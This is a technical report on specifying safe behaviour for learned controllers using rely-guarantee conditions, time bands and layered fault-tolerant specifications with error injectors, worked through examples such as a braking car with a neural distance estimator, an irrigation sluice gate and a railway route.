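# Formal specification of safe behaviour for learned controllers under distribution shift

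## The control loop, the learned controller and the rely-guarantee idea

A formal specification states in mathematical notation what a system must do, precisely enough that a person or a program can prove whether a design meets it. Engineers have long written such specifications for hand-written software. A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that has been trained on examples to control a physical system. It is a harder case because nobody can tell from its code what it will do in conditions unlike those examples.

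Rely-guarantee conditions are one notation for specifying a controller's safe behaviour. They pair each requirement on a component with the changes in its surroundings that it must tolerate. The notation comes from the study of concurrent programs, and it suits controllers because their surroundings also keep changing while they compute.

### The loop and the network's place in it

A control loop has four parts. A sensor measures something in the physical world, a controller turns the measurement into a command, an actuator carries out the command, and the physical world responds, which changes the next measurement. In a car that brakes automatically for an obstacle, the camera is the sensor and the brakes are the actuator. The physical world is the road, the obstacle and the moving mass of the car.

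Mazzara (2010), in *Deriving Specifications of Dependable Systems*, stresses that a computer can learn about its surroundings and alter them only through sensors and actuators. Burns, Hayes and Jones (2019), in *Deriving specifications of control programs for cyber physical systems*, conclude that the controller for an irrigation gate would therefore behave equally well if an engineer connected it to a simulator instead of a gate. The requirement on the car concerns the distance between its bumper and an obstacle, but the software handles only pixels and brake commands. Any proof that the software prevents a collision therefore needs assumptions about how the pixels and commands correspond to the road.

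A neural network can do either of two jobs in this loop. It can estimate the state, in which case it takes the camera image and returns a distance. A short hand-written rule then compares that distance with the car's stopping distance and decides whether to brake. Or the network can choose the action, in which case it takes the distance and the speed and returns the brake command. Some designs use a single network for both jobs, which takes the image and returns the brake command.

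What engineers can specify depends on where the network sits in the control loop. If it estimates distance, they can state a perception error bound, a limit on how far the estimate may lie from the true value, and then prove the braking rule correct for every estimate within that bound. If the network chooses the command, there is no single right answer to compare its output with, so the specification has to constrain what its commands lead to over the following seconds. A single network that does both jobs may contain no explicit distance estimate to which a bound could apply.

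The environment is everything outside the specified component that can change the component's inputs or the effects of its actions, including sensors, actuators and attackers. What counts as the environment depends on where the engineer sets the component's boundary. If the engineer is specifying only the braking rule, the network that estimates the distance is part of the environment.

### Traces and safety properties

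At any moment the system has a state, which for the car might consist of the true distance, the speed, the latest estimate and the current brake command. A trace is the sequence of states in one complete run. A specification defines which traces are acceptable.

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. In Mazzara's railway example, safety means that trains never collide, and liveness means that they travel from origin to destination. Unlike a liveness violation, a safety violation can always be proved from a finite prefix of the trace, whatever happens later. "The distance to the obstacle stays above zero" is a safety property of the car, which the car can satisfy by never leaving the garage.

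### Preconditions, postconditions and what they leave out

The older way to specify a program is to give a precondition, which describes the states in which the program may start, and a postcondition, which relates the final state to the initial one. In a 1983 journal article, the computer scientist Cliff Jones gives the example of a program that takes a set S of integers and returns its smallest element r. The precondition is S ≠ ∅, because an empty set has no smallest element. The postcondition is r ∈ S ∧ (∀e ∈ S)(r ≤ e). Any program that returns such an r for every non-empty S is acceptable, whatever method it uses.

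The two conditions describe the state at the start and end of the run. They work as long as nothing else changes the program's variables in between. In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, Jones makes explicit the hidden assumption that a value the program stores in a variable is still there when the program next reads it. Interference breaks this assumption, because the environment changes the state while the program is running.

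The damage from interference is easiest to see in a loop. The usual proof of a loop uses an invariant, which is a statement that holds before every pass, and a quantity that shrinks on each pass, so that the loop must end. *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (Hayes, Meinicke and Jones, 2025) lists four ways interference defeats this proof. Another process can make the invariant false or increase the quantity that should shrink. It can also make the loop's test false after the program has evaluated it but before the body starts, or make the test true again just as the loop exits. The third can happen in the car, because the test "far enough away to wait" can be true when the controller evaluates it and false by the time the command reaches the brakes.

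### The repair, on a two-process program

The greatest common divisor of two positive integers a and b is the largest number that divides both. Mazzara specifies a program in which two processes compute it together, P1 by decreasing a and P2 by decreasing b. *Parallel GCD*, an exercise from the VerifyThis program-verification competition, gives code of this kind. While a ≠ b, P1 repeats "if a > b, replace a by a − b", and P2 repeats "if b > a, replace b by b − a".

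Suppose a = 4 and b = 6. P2 subtracts, giving (4, 2), and then P1 subtracts, giving (2, 2). Both loops end, and the answer is 2. If P1 ran alone from (4, 6), it would loop forever because its test a > b would stay false. P1 also cannot tolerate arbitrary interference from other processes. If a third process changed b from 6 to 5 at the start, the two loops would run correctly but return 1, which is the wrong answer for 4 and 6. A precondition and a postcondition for P1 cannot express what it needs from the other processes.

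Jones's repair adds two conditions, each a relation between the state before a step and the state after it. The component may assume that every step its environment takes satisfies the rely condition, and every step the component takes must satisfy the guarantee condition. Below, a and b are the values before a step, and a′ and b′ are the values after it. The specification of P1 is as follows.

| Condition | What it constrains | For P1 |
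|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The state at the start | a > 0 ∧ b > 0 |
| Postcondition | The final state, compared with the first | a′ = b′ = gcd(a, b) |
| Rely | Every step of the environment | a′ = a ∧ (a ≥ b ⇒ b′ = b) ∧ gcd(a′, b′) = gcd(a, b) |
| Guarantee | Every step of P1 | b′ = b ∧ (a ≤ b ⇒ a′ = a) ∧ gcd(a′, b′) = gcd(a, b) |

Each process relies on what the other guarantees. Only P1 writes to a, and b does not change while a ≥ b, so if P1 finds that a > b, this is still true when it subtracts. Once the two numbers are equal, neither can change again, so both loops can stop. The last clause keeps the greatest common divisor constant from step to step, so the common value at the end is the greatest common divisor of the original pair. The comparison a ≥ b must refer to the values before the step. Otherwise, P2's correct step from (4, 6) to (4, 2) would count as a violation.

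These relations ensure that the answer is right if the program stops, but not that the program stops. P2 could raise b from 6 to 10 without breaking any clause, since the greatest common divisor of 4 and 10 is also 2. Adding 0 < b′ ≤ b to P1's rely condition would exclude that. P2 could also do nothing, and Jones's rely conditions cannot forbid this because he requires them to be reflexive, meaning that they permit a step that changes nothing. Progress is a liveness property and needs a separate assumption, here that both processes keep getting turns to run.

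Rely conditions can be strict or loose. The strictest is "nothing changes", which Jones makes the default for any specification without a rely condition. On this reading, specifying a controller by only a precondition and a postcondition assumes that the road does not change while the controller computes. Jones uses a looser condition in his parallel search program, where several processes look for the first entry in a list that passes some test and share a variable t that holds the lowest position found so far. Each process relies on its own part of the list staying unchanged and on t′ ≤ t, which means the other processes may lower t but never raise it.

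Two processes are compatible if each one's guarantee implies the other's rely condition. Developers can check this before they write either program. In earlier methods, they wrote the processes first, proved each one correct in isolation and then checked whether the proofs interfered with one another. Jones objected that a failure in this last check might expose a mistaken assumption that developers had already built on. Burns and colleagues point out that, with rely and guarantee conditions, a component can be judged against its own specification alone. A manufacturer could replace a distance-estimating network with a retrained one and keep the proof of the braking rule if the new network meets the same conditions.

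### When the environment breaks the rely condition

A developer may assume the preconditions and rely conditions, and the code must meet the postconditions and guarantees. The method's central rule is therefore that the component must satisfy its guarantee as long as every environment step satisfies the rely condition. After a step that breaks the rely condition, the component has no further obligations.

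In the 2025 formulation by Hayes and colleagues, an environment step that violates the rely condition puts the program into a state called abort, from which any behaviour is acceptable. The program's obligations do not return, even if the environment later satisfies the rely condition again. What the program did before the violation must still satisfy the guarantee. In the divisor example, once the third process has changed b from 6 to 5, P1 may return 1, return 1,000 or overwrite b and still meet its specification.

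This division of labour is sensible between two programs, because the developer of P1 can ask for a proof that P2 meets its guarantee, but nobody can prove that the weather will satisfy a rely condition. Suppose the car's rely condition includes the perception error bound, and low sun pushes a single estimate outside it. A controller that never braked again from that frame on would still satisfy the specification. Engineers therefore want weaker guarantees that still hold when the strong assumption fails. Mazzara (2012), in *On Methods for the Formal Specification of Fault Tolerant Systems*, builds them around an error injector, a process that represents the faulty environment.

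### From parallel programs to physical surroundings

The rely-guarantee idea dates from June 1981, when Jones's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (Jones, 1981), extended a method for developing ordinary programs to parallel tasks that change shared variables. The 1983 article followed. For two decades, the environment considered was mostly other software.

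In *Determining the specification of a control system from that of its environment*, Hayes, Jackson and Jones (2003) observed that for a system that interacts with the physical world, finding the right specification can be as hard as writing the program. They proposed specifying the behaviour of the relevant parts of the physical world too, and recording exactly what the developers assume about everything outside the computer. The resulting specification is a kind of assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the component must meet when the assumption holds.

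The move brings in quantities that vary continuously. Burns and colleagues mention car brakes as an application, and note that an assumed maximum rate of change of speed can be used to decide how often a sensor must take a reading. Such assumptions need careful wording, because Jones requires rely conditions to be transitive as well as reflexive, so that two permitted steps in a row amount to one permitted step and a process can pause and resume without losing its assumption. "The distance changes by at most one metre between camera frames" is not transitive, since the distance can change by two metres over two frames. Including the clock time t in the state solves the problem. If d is the distance and c the highest possible closing speed, the relation |d′ − d| ≤ c · (t′ − t) holds over any number of steps if it holds over each one.

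### Faults, shifted distributions and adversarial inputs

Dependability engineering, the study of systems that people must be able to trust, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is something that can cause an error, such as dirt on the camera lens. An error is a wrong value in the system's state, such as a distance estimate that is too long. A failure is a departure from correct service that someone outside the system can observe, such as a car braking too late. A fault may lie dormant for years without causing an error, and an error may disappear before it causes a failure, for instance when the next frame corrects the estimate. One component's failure can also be a fault for another component. When the estimating network fails to deliver a good distance, for example, that failure is a fault for the braking rule.

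Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of situations in training or testing and the distribution in use. For example, a network may learn to estimate distance from pictures of dry summer roads and then have to work in November fog. No part of the car has broken, and the network computes exactly the function that training produced. The fault has been dormant in the network since training, and fog activates it. This definition fits awkwardly with rely conditions, which apply to one step at a time, because a distribution describes how often situations occur over many journeys. A single foggy frame may well have appeared among the training pictures, so it does not by itself show a shift.

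An adversarial input is one that someone chooses to make the network err. An attacker might design a pattern against the network, print it, and stick it to the back of a parked van so that the network reports an empty road. The problem here does lie in individual images, and a designer can try to bound how far an attacker may alter them. The work on rely-guarantee conditions for physical systems offers little help in choosing that bound, since Burns and colleagues leave security out of their framework. Unlike dirt or fog, an attacker can search the images within any bound for the one on which the network does worst.

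## Deriving the controller's specification for normal conditions

Rely and guarantee conditions give an engineer a notation, but not a way to find the right conditions for a particular controller. In 2003, Hayes, Jackson and Jones proposed a procedure for finding them, often called HJJ after their surnames. It begins with the behaviour the client wants in the physical world and works inwards to the software.

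### The four steps

The procedure depends on Jackson's distinction between requirements and specifications in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*. A requirement is a desired relationship between things in the environment, such as the gap between a car and an obstacle. A specification describes machine behaviour sufficient to achieve the requirement, and may mention only things the machine shares with its environment, such as a sensor reading or a motor signal. HJJ derives the specification from the requirement in four steps.

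1. State the requirement in terms of the physical world.
2. Draw the boundary of the system, which separates what the engineer is designing from what is already there.
3. Record what the controller may assume about each physical part as rely conditions, and agree them with the client.
4. Derive what the controller must guarantee so that the requirement follows from its guarantees and the assumptions together.

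Burns and colleagues compare the last step of the derivation to subtraction. The engineer starts from the requirement, takes away what the physical parts contribute, and leaves the rest to the software. Checking a finished design is more like addition, because the engineer combines the controller's specification with the assumptions and checks whether together they meet the requirement.

Accounts of the method differ on the order of the first two steps. Jones (2009), in the conference slides *From PFA to HJJ*, puts the boundary before the requirement, and concedes that no fixed rule determines how wide a system is. Mazzara also starts with the boundary, and his railway example shows that the boundary affects whether a statement counts as an assumption. The railway's documents include the statement that trains stop at red signals. For an engineer writing control software for an existing track,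 this is an assumption about the environment. But if the engineer is designing the whole railway, signals are only one possible way to keep trains from colliding and should not appear until a later step.

### Why assumptions instead of a model

In the third step, the engineer could instead build a complete model of the physical parts and calculate how they respond to every command. Burns and colleagues consider this unrealistic in general. For a system that plots the possible future positions of aircraft, for example, they would record an assumption about how the messages sent to a pilot relate to the expected rate of climb, and would leave out the flow of air over the wings. Where people are part of the system, assumptions are the only option, since nobody can model a human mind.

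Assumptions are also easier to review. A client who could not check a set of differential equations can probably judge whether a gate opens within a minute. In *Extending Rely-Guarantee thinking to handle Real-Time Scheduling*, Jones and Burns (2023) expect the people who decide whether to deploy the system in a particular place to review and approve each rely condition on a physical component.

The contrast with modelling is less sharp in practice. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) models the robot's motion with differential equations and uses a theorem prover to show that the robot avoids obstacles. But the model lets an obstacle move in any way that respects a known maximum speed, and lets a position sensor return any value within an error range. These bounds are rely conditions in another notation. The equations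 let the prover handle robots that steer and brake at the same time, which a short list of assumptions would not. The model still needs review because, as Mitsch and colleagues point out, a proof cannot show whether it is realistic.

### Time bands

Burns and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a sluice gate that controls the flow of water through an irrigation ditch. A motor raises and lowers the gate. One sensor detects when the gate is at the top, and another detects when it is at the bottom.

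Earlier versions of the example used a single time axis. A formula on Jones's slides requires that, over any period of at least six hours, the gate is open for one sixth of the time and closed for five sixths, within a tolerance. Combining such ratios with the details of how long the mechanism takes to move caused difficulties. One draft put both in a single formula, which the authors found on close inspection forced the pattern of the first hour to repeat in every later period.

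Burns and Hayes (2010) provided the remedy in *A Timeband Framework for Modelling Real-Time Systems*. A time band describes the system at one time scale. Its granularity is its unit of time, and its precision is the longest an event may last and still count as instantaneous. Neighbouring bands typically differ in granularity by a factor of 10 to 100. Within a band, the engineer treats slower processes as constant and faster ones as immediate. Similarly, a lecturer assumes that the curriculum will not change during the lecture and that her laptop changes slides at once, although it may take up to a second.

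Precision is a tolerance on times, like the tolerances engineers routinely set for lengths and weights. Burns and Hayes ask what a deadline of 15 milliseconds means, and whether a delay of 10 microseconds would matter. Such a delay would not matter in a band with a precision of one millisecond.

The sluice gate needs three bands.

| Band | Granularity | Precision | What the engineer distinguishes | What the controller does |
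|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1 hour | 3 minutes | The gate is open or closed | Opens and closes the gate on a schedule |
| Minute | 1 minute | 3 seconds | The gate may also be in between, and the motor is running or stopped | Sets the direction, starts the motor, waits for a sensor, stops the motor |
| Second | 1 second | 10 milliseconds | The motor may also be starting or stopping | Switches the power and waits |

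### From the gate to a motor and two sensors

The client's requirement belongs in the hour band. Once the parties have settled on a sluice gate, it is more natural to state how long the gate should be open and closed, for example two hours and ten hours, than to ask for a quantity of water. The controller opens the gate, waits two hours, closes it, waits ten hours and repeats. In this band, opening is a single event that takes the gate from closed to open, and the rely condition is "true", so the schedule assumes nothing. By placing the requirement here, the client accepts that three minutes either way do not matter.

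The minute band shows how the gate opens. Burns and colleagues treat the motor, gate and sensors as one physical unit and record what it guarantees:

- If the motor runs upwards, the gate is open within one minute, and if it runs downwards, the gate is closed within one minute.
- While the motor is stopped, the gate does not move.
- The top sensor is on exactly when the gate is open, and the bottom sensor is on exactly when it is closed.

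These guarantees become the controller's rely conditions, slightly weakened to allow the gate two minutes to open instead of one. The physical unit has its own rely conditions, which become guarantees of the controller. The controller must stop the motor immediately (within the band's precision of three seconds) when the gate reaches either end. It must also never change the motor's direction while the motor is running, because that could damage the mechanism.

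The specification for opening the gate still has the postcondition "the gate is open", which the software cannot observe. Under the assumption that the top sensor is on exactly when the gate is open, the engineer can write "the top sensor is on" wherever the specification mentions an open gate. The controller now relies on the top sensor coming on within two minutes of the motor starting upwards, and its postcondition is that the top sensor is on. A short program can achieve this by setting the direction to up, starting the motor, waiting for the top sensor and stopping the motor. Two minutes of travel and two delays of up to three seconds fit easily within the three minutes that the hour band allows for one event.

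The precision also determines how quickly the software has to detect the sensor's signal. The controller must respond if the sensor stays on for three seconds or longer, but its response to a shorter signal is optional. The specification has to allow some such freedom because a program samples its sensors at intervals and can miss a brief signal.

The second band includes the time the motor takes to start and stop. The direction must now stay the same until the motor has stopped. Because the software can only switch the power, the specification also assumes that the motor is fully running or stopped within one second of the switch. The resulting code switches the power on or off and then waits two seconds, twice as long as the assumption requires.

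The controller's specification consists of all three bands, not just the finest. The physical unit satisfies a separate description in the minute band and in the second band. The specification describes normal operation, in which the gate does not jam and the sensors do not fail.

In his 2009 slides, Jones described time bands as promising but too complicated for his taste, and he suspected that precision was the only part he needed. Ten years later he co-wrote the three-band specification of the sluice gate, and in *A Rely-Guarantee Specification of Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, Jones and Burns (2021) say that the bands make the rely and guarantee conditions easier to understand. His suspicion still seems right for a system in which only one time scale matters, such as a car braking for an obstacle.

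### A car that brakes for an obstacle

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes decelerate it at 8 m/s² or more. Every 0.1 s, a neural network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, with an error of at most 1 m.

The true distance d between the car and the obstacle must stay above zero. The requirement can be this simple because the obstacle stands still, so only the car can cause a collision. If obstacles could move, one could hit the car while it was parked. For that case, Mitsch and colleagues prove a weaker property called passive safety, in which the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens.

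The system boundary encloses only the braking rule, which switches the brakes on or off. Everything else, including the network, is environment.

The threshold for braking is the sum of three distances. A car with speed v and deceleration b needs v²/2b to stop, which here is 400/16 = 25 m. It may travel another 20 × 0.1 = 2 m before the next estimate arrives. The estimate may also be 1 m too long. The rule must therefore require braking when the estimate is 25 + 2 + 1 = 28 m or less.

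In the conditions below, m is the latest estimate and s is the time since it arrived. A prime again marks the value after a step.

| Part of the environment | Rely condition | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and driver | The car never exceeds 20 m/s and never reverses | 0 ≤ v ≤ 20 |
| Obstacle | It stands still | d falls by exactly the distance the car travels |
| Brakes | While they are on, they slow the car by at least 8 m/s² | v² − v′² ≥ 16 · (d − d′) |
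| Camera and computer | A new estimate arrives at least every 0.1 s | s ≤ 0.1 |
| Network | Each new estimate is within 1 m of the true distance | \|m − d\| ≤ 1 when s = 0 |

The brake condition uses the fact that a car decelerating at b over x metres reduces the square of its speed by 2bx. In this form the condition is transitive, as rely conditions must be.

The precondition is that d > 25 when the first estimate arrives. If the obstacle first came into view at 20 m, no braking rule could prevent the collision.

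The guarantee has two clauses. The brakes are on whenever m ≤ 28, and the rule leaves them off whenever m > 28. Safety needs only the first clause, but a rule that always braked would satisfy that clause too. Mitsch and colleagues deal with the same problem by proving both that their robots are safe and that they can still reach waypoints and pass through intersections.

### Proof of the worst case

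An estimate becomes less accurate as it ages, because the car keeps moving. The estimate is at most 1 m too long when it arrives, and the true distance then shrinks by at most 20 m every second, so m − d ≤ 1 + 20s at any moment. Since s never exceeds 0.1, the latest estimate is never more than 3 m too long.

The proof shows that d > v²/16 at all times, which means that the car always has room to stop.

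- At the start, d > 25 by the precondition. Since v ≤ 20, v²/16 is at most 25.
- While m > 28, the brakes are off and the true distance is at least m − 3, which is more than 25. Again v²/16 is at most 25.
- While m ≤ 28, the brakes are on. For every x metres that the car travels, d falls by x and v²/16 falls by at least x. The difference between them cannot shrink, so d stays above v²/16.

Since v²/16 is never negative, d is always above zero. The argument does not require the rule to keep braking once it has begun. If a later estimate rises above 28 m and the rule releases the brakes for one cycle, the second case applies and the car still has room to stop.

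In the worst case, the car is 27.01 m from the obstacle and the network's estimate is 28.01 m, so the rule does not trigger braking. By the next estimate the car is 25.01 m away, and any estimate within the error bound is at most 26.01 m, so the rule triggers braking. With the weakest permitted brakes, the car stops one centimetre from the obstacle. A threshold of 27.9 m would be too low. The network could estimate 27.95 m at a true distance of 26.95 m, braking would begin at 24.95 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. If the network instead underestimates the distance, giving 28 m when the obstacle is 29 m away, the car stops up to 4 m short.

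The example treats image processing and brake response as instantaneous. Since the threshold has no slack, every 10 milliseconds of real delay would add 0.2 m to it. Burns and colleagues give the rule that a reading's accuracy is limited by how much the measured quantity can change within the precision of the band. A precision that is harmless when controlling a sluice gate can therefore matter for a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s.

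Mitsch and colleagues' machine-checked proofs account for reaction delay, sensor uncertainty and imperfect actuators. Their bounds are symbolic, so one proof covers every choice of numbers. In symbols, the car's threshold is v²/(2b) + vT + e, where T is the time between estimates and e is the perception error bound. This gives 60.25 m at 30 m/s.

### The assumption about the network

Engineers can check most of the rely conditions in familiar ways. They can limit the speed in software and read the frame rate from the camera's data sheet. A brake manufacturer can state a minimum deceleration for a given road surface, because friction is understood well enough for tests at a few speeds to support conclusions about the speeds in between. The condition that the obstacle stands still limits the scope of the example.

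The 1 m error bound is the assumption about the network itself. Like the assumption that the sluice gate's top sensor is on exactly when the gate is open, it links a value inside the software to a fact about the physical world. For the sluice gate, this link depends on one physical quantity, the gate's height, and a manufacturer can test a sensor over its whole range.

The network's estimate depends on every pixel of the image, including those affected by the obstacle's colour, the lighting and the background. The camera's data sheet lists its resolution and frame rate, but neither determines the size of the estimate's error, which depends on the weights that training produced. The same network trained on different images would make different errors, even with the same camera in the same car.

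Developers can run the network on test images and record the largest error, but other images may produce larger errors. The proof needs a bound that holds for every image the camera might deliver on the approach, because an error on a single frame can cause a collision. Suppose the network reports 28.1 m when the true distance is 26.6 m, an error of 1.5 m. Under the rule, the car waits one more cycle, begins to brake at 24.6 m, and hits the obstacle at about 2.5 m/s. A network with an average error of 20 centimetres could still make an error this large on one frame.

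Burns and colleagues preferred assumptions to models because people can review them. A client can review the claim that a gate opens within two minutes, and a brake engineer can review the figure of 8 m/s². This assumption can't be reviewed in the same way, because nobody can tell from experience or from reading the weights whether a network's error stays within 1 m on every image. Whoever approves the deployment therefore needs evidence for that bound from mathematical analysis of the network or from statistical tests.

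## Adding layers for abnormal conditions with an error injector

The proof that the car stops in time assumes brakes that slow it by at least 8 m/s² and a new distance estimate every 0.1 s. On a wet road the brakes may manage only 5 m/s². The assumption about the brakes is then false, so the braking rule no longer requires anything of the controller, even though the weaker brakes could still remove more than half of the car's energy before an impact. To keep braking mandatory in this case, an engineer has to add a second rely-guarantee pair, with a weaker assumption about the brakes and a weaker guarantee about the outcome. A layered specification contains several such pairs.

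### Faults as interference

*Enhancing the tractability of rely/guarantee specifications in the development of interfering operations* (Collette and Jones, 2000) proposes treating faults as interference. A fault, like a concurrent process, changes the state in ways the component's designer cannot control, so the notation for parallel programs can already describe it. In the divisor program, P1's rely condition limits what P2 may do to b. A rely condition can likewise limit what a failing sensor may do to a stored reading.

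Gärtner's *Transformational Approaches to the Specification and Verification of Fault-Tolerant Systems* surveys a different approach, in which the engineer transforms the program to include the effects of faults and then reasons about the transformed version. Treating faults as interference leaves the program unchanged and puts the faults in a separate process.

*Different Perspectives for Reasoning about Problems and Faults* (Mazzara, 2009) introduces layered fault-tolerant specification, a method based on the interference view. One layer describes normal behaviour, and one or more further layers describe abnormal behaviour. A single specification could express the same requirements, but Mazzara argues for layers because he expects everyone involved to find them easier to understand.

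The separate process is the error injector, which represents the faulty environment. It runs beside the component and changes the state that they share. In testing, a fault injector usually means a tool that disturbs a running system to see how it copes, but Mazzara's injector exists only in the specification. Before writing it, the engineer chooses a fault model, which states what can go wrong and what cannot. Mazzara lists three kinds of fault:

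- A lost update has no effect, as if nobody had made it. In the car, a camera image never reaches the network.
- A duplicated update takes effect twice. The network receives the same image two times in a row.
- A fabricated update has no legitimate source. The braking rule receives a distance that the network never computed.

Mazzara holds that fabricated updates are always deliberate, which seems too narrow. Burns and colleagues discuss a sensor that flickers because of a bad connection, and nobody intends the false signals it produces.

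The injector has its own rely and guarantee conditions. Its rely condition is "true", because nobody can expect the program to behave in a way that suits the faults. Its guarantee condition limits what the faults can do, and the component's rely condition in the abnormal layer must permit everything this guarantee permits. The injector represents the environment, so it cannot represent a fault inside the component. When Mazzara restated the method in 2024, he described the injector as a model of *expected* erroneous interference, meaning faults that someone has anticipated.

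### A second layer for a railway route

Mazzara's railway example illustrates an abnormal layer. The track consists of blocks, each of which may hold at most one train. A route is a sequence of neighbouring blocks, and a train must reserve a whole route before entering it. Sensors detect which blocks contain a train.

The abnormal layer deals with a sensor failure that leaves a block marked as occupied after the train has left. To express this, Mazzara adds a third value, "maintenance", to a route's availability, which could previously be "available" or "reserved". The operation that reserves route r for train t then has two rely-guarantee pairs.

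| | Normal layer | Abnormal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rely | r is available and all its blocks are free | r is available |
| Guarantee for the route | r becomes reserved | r goes into maintenance |
| Guarantee for the blocks | All blocks of r become occupied | All blocks of r become occupied |
| Guarantee for the train | t receives route r | t receives no route |
| Guarantee for the points | They move to the positions that r requires | None |

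The abnormal layer cancels the journey to preserve safety. The train gets no route, and because the operation marks every block of r as occupied, no other train can obtain a route through those blocks under the normal layer.

Read literally, the two layers contradict each other. The abnormal rely condition is the normal one with one clause removed, so whenever the normal condition holds, both do, and the operation would have to reserve the route and also put it into maintenance. Mazzara evidently means the abnormal layer to apply only when some block is not free. Iliasov, Dotti and Romanovsky, in *Structuring Specifications with Modes*, avoid the problem by requiring the assumptions of different modes to be mutually exclusive and together cover every permitted state. Their rule would also expose a gap in the railway example, because neither layer covers a request for a route that another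 train has already reserved. A third layer could refuse such a request.

Normal traffic can trigger the abnormal layer too. If two routes share a block and a train has reserved one of them, the shared block is occupied, but the other route still counts as available. When a train requests that other route, the operation puts the route into maintenance, although no sensor has failed. None of Mazzara's five operations takes a route out of maintenance. The trains remain safe, but a busy junction would gradually shut down. An abnormal layer therefore needs a condition that distinguishes the fault from ordinary events and a way back to normal service.

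### A counting program and its recovery line

The railway example leaves the injector implicit. Mazzara writes one out in full for a small program that counts up to a given number n. The program copies n into a variable w. (Mazzara calls this variable n′, but here a prime marks the value after a step.) It then loops, lowering w by 1 and raising a counter by 1 on each pass, until w reaches 0. Without interference, the counter starts at 0 and ends at n.

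The injector may add 1 to w whenever w is above 0. This represents a lost update, because it cancels one of the program's subtractions. An unprotected program would then make one pass too many and return 4 for n = 3. Mazzara's protected version checks on every pass whether w + count = n. If so, the program takes a normal step; otherwise, a recovery line recalculates w from n and count, neither of which the injector can change.

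The recovery line in Mazzara's paper, w := n − count − 1, makes w too small by 1. The table compares it with w := n − count, for n = 3 and one injection after the first pass.

| Event | w and count with the printed line | w and count with w := n − count |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Pass 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Injection | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Pass 2, recovery | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
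| Pass 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Pass 4 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 3 |

With the printed line, w + count stays at 2, so the check fails on every later pass and the program never stops. A second injection at this point would raise the sum to 3 and let the program stop.

For n = 1, the program stops with the wrong answer. An injection before the first check raises w to 2, the check fails, the recovery line sets w to 0, and the program returns 0. Setting w to n − count repairs both cases. This correction is this report's own, not Mazzara's.

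The −1 also occurs in the program's guarantee condition, w = n − count − 1, so it is more than a misprint in one line. Mazzara concludes from this condition that w + count always equals n − 1, and that the counter therefore ends at n. But when w is 0, the condition makes the counter n − 1. The condition does hold briefly during each undisturbed normal step, after the program lowers w and before it raises the counter, which may be where the −1 came from.

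The printed rely condition contains another slip, requiring the environment to lower w. The injector guarantees to raise w, and Mazzara's explanation makes clear that he means it to rise. A rely condition that fits the injector is n′ = n ∧ count′ = count ∧ w′ ≥ w. The ≥ also permits a step in which nothing changes, as Jones requires.

Iliasov and colleagues cite field experience with telephone switching systems, where design faults in exception handling or recovery caused up to two thirds of system failures.

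### Why the fault model needs a bound

With the corrected line, the program returns n whenever it stops, however often the injector acts. The sum w + count starts at n. Injections can only raise it, a normal step leaves it unchanged, and the recovery line sets it back to n. The sum is therefore at least n at the start of each pass, so count is at least n when w reaches 0. Also, count cannot exceed n, because the program raises it only after finding that w is above 0 and equal to n − count, which means that count is still below n.

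The program needs n passes in which the check succeeds, plus any recovery passes the injector causes. Each recovery pass makes the sum correct again, so another can happen only after another injection. With k injections, there are at most k recovery passes and n + k passes in total. Several injections between two checks add only one recovery pass.

If the injector can act without limit, it can prevent the program from stopping. For n = 3, it raises w from 3 to 4 before the first check, the recovery line resets w to 3, and the injector raises it to 4 again before the next check. If this repeats forever, the counter stays at 0. A proof of termination therefore needs a bound on the faults. A limit on the total number of injections is enough, and so is the weaker assumption that the injector eventually leaves n passes undisturbed.

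Mazzara says that faults are infrequent, but his injector's guarantee does not limit their frequency. The guarantee relates the state before one step to the state after it, and neither state records how many injections have already happened. The engineer can add that number to the state as a variable i and require i′ ≤ k at every step. Including the clock time in the state solved a similar problem for rely conditions about speed. This limit fits Gärtner's definition of fault tolerance as correctness in the presence of "a certain amount" of faulty behaviour by the environment.

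### Challenging the rely conditions

An error injector can only describe faults that somebody has already thought of. Mazzara expects software to check whether the layers are consistent, but he leaves people to invent each new layer. Burns and colleagues offer a more systematic way to start, because a specification derived by their method already lists every assumption it makes about the physical parts, and any of these could turn out to be false.

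The engineer takes each rely condition in turn, asks how it could fail, looks for a weaker condition that would still hold, and records what the controller can guarantee under it. The sluice gate's hour band has no rely conditions, so the engineer starts with the minute band, which has three for when the controller opens the gate.

| Rely condition | How it could fail | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
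| If the motor runs upwards, the gate is open within 2 minutes | The motor is broken, the power is off or the gate is jammed | Allow 3 minutes, and try moving the gate down and up again |
| While the motor is stopped, the gate does not move | An open gate slowly sinks under its own weight | Check periodically that the top sensor is still on |
| The top sensor is on exactly when the gate is open | The sensor fails | Install several sensors, or limit how long the motor runs |

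The software cannot tell a broken motor from a missing power supply or a jam, because the top sensor stays off in each case. The weaker condition does not require the software to distinguish them. The mechanism should open the gate within one minute, so allowing three minutes gives the controller two more to try to free it. If the gate is still not open after three minutes, the opening has failed in the hour band, and the controller in that band could abandon the schedule and switch on a warning light. A failure in one time band becomes a fault for the next coarser band to handle.

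Each of these responses adds behaviour that is not in the original specification, so the engineer must extend the specification as well as the code. The added behaviour includes any check of a rely condition during operation, which Burns and colleagues do not expect a controller to perform by default.

A failed top sensor is the most serious case, because the controller may keep waiting for its signal after the gate is fully open and run the motor until it burns out. Burns and colleagues suggest a layer with the rely condition "true" and the guarantee that the motor never runs for more than 3 minutes in any 30 minutes. This guarantee does not depend on the sensor, the gate or the mechanism. It is also compatible with the normal layer, in which the motor runs for little more than two minutes at a time and then rests for hours. However, once the controller has cut the power, the gate's position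 is unknown.

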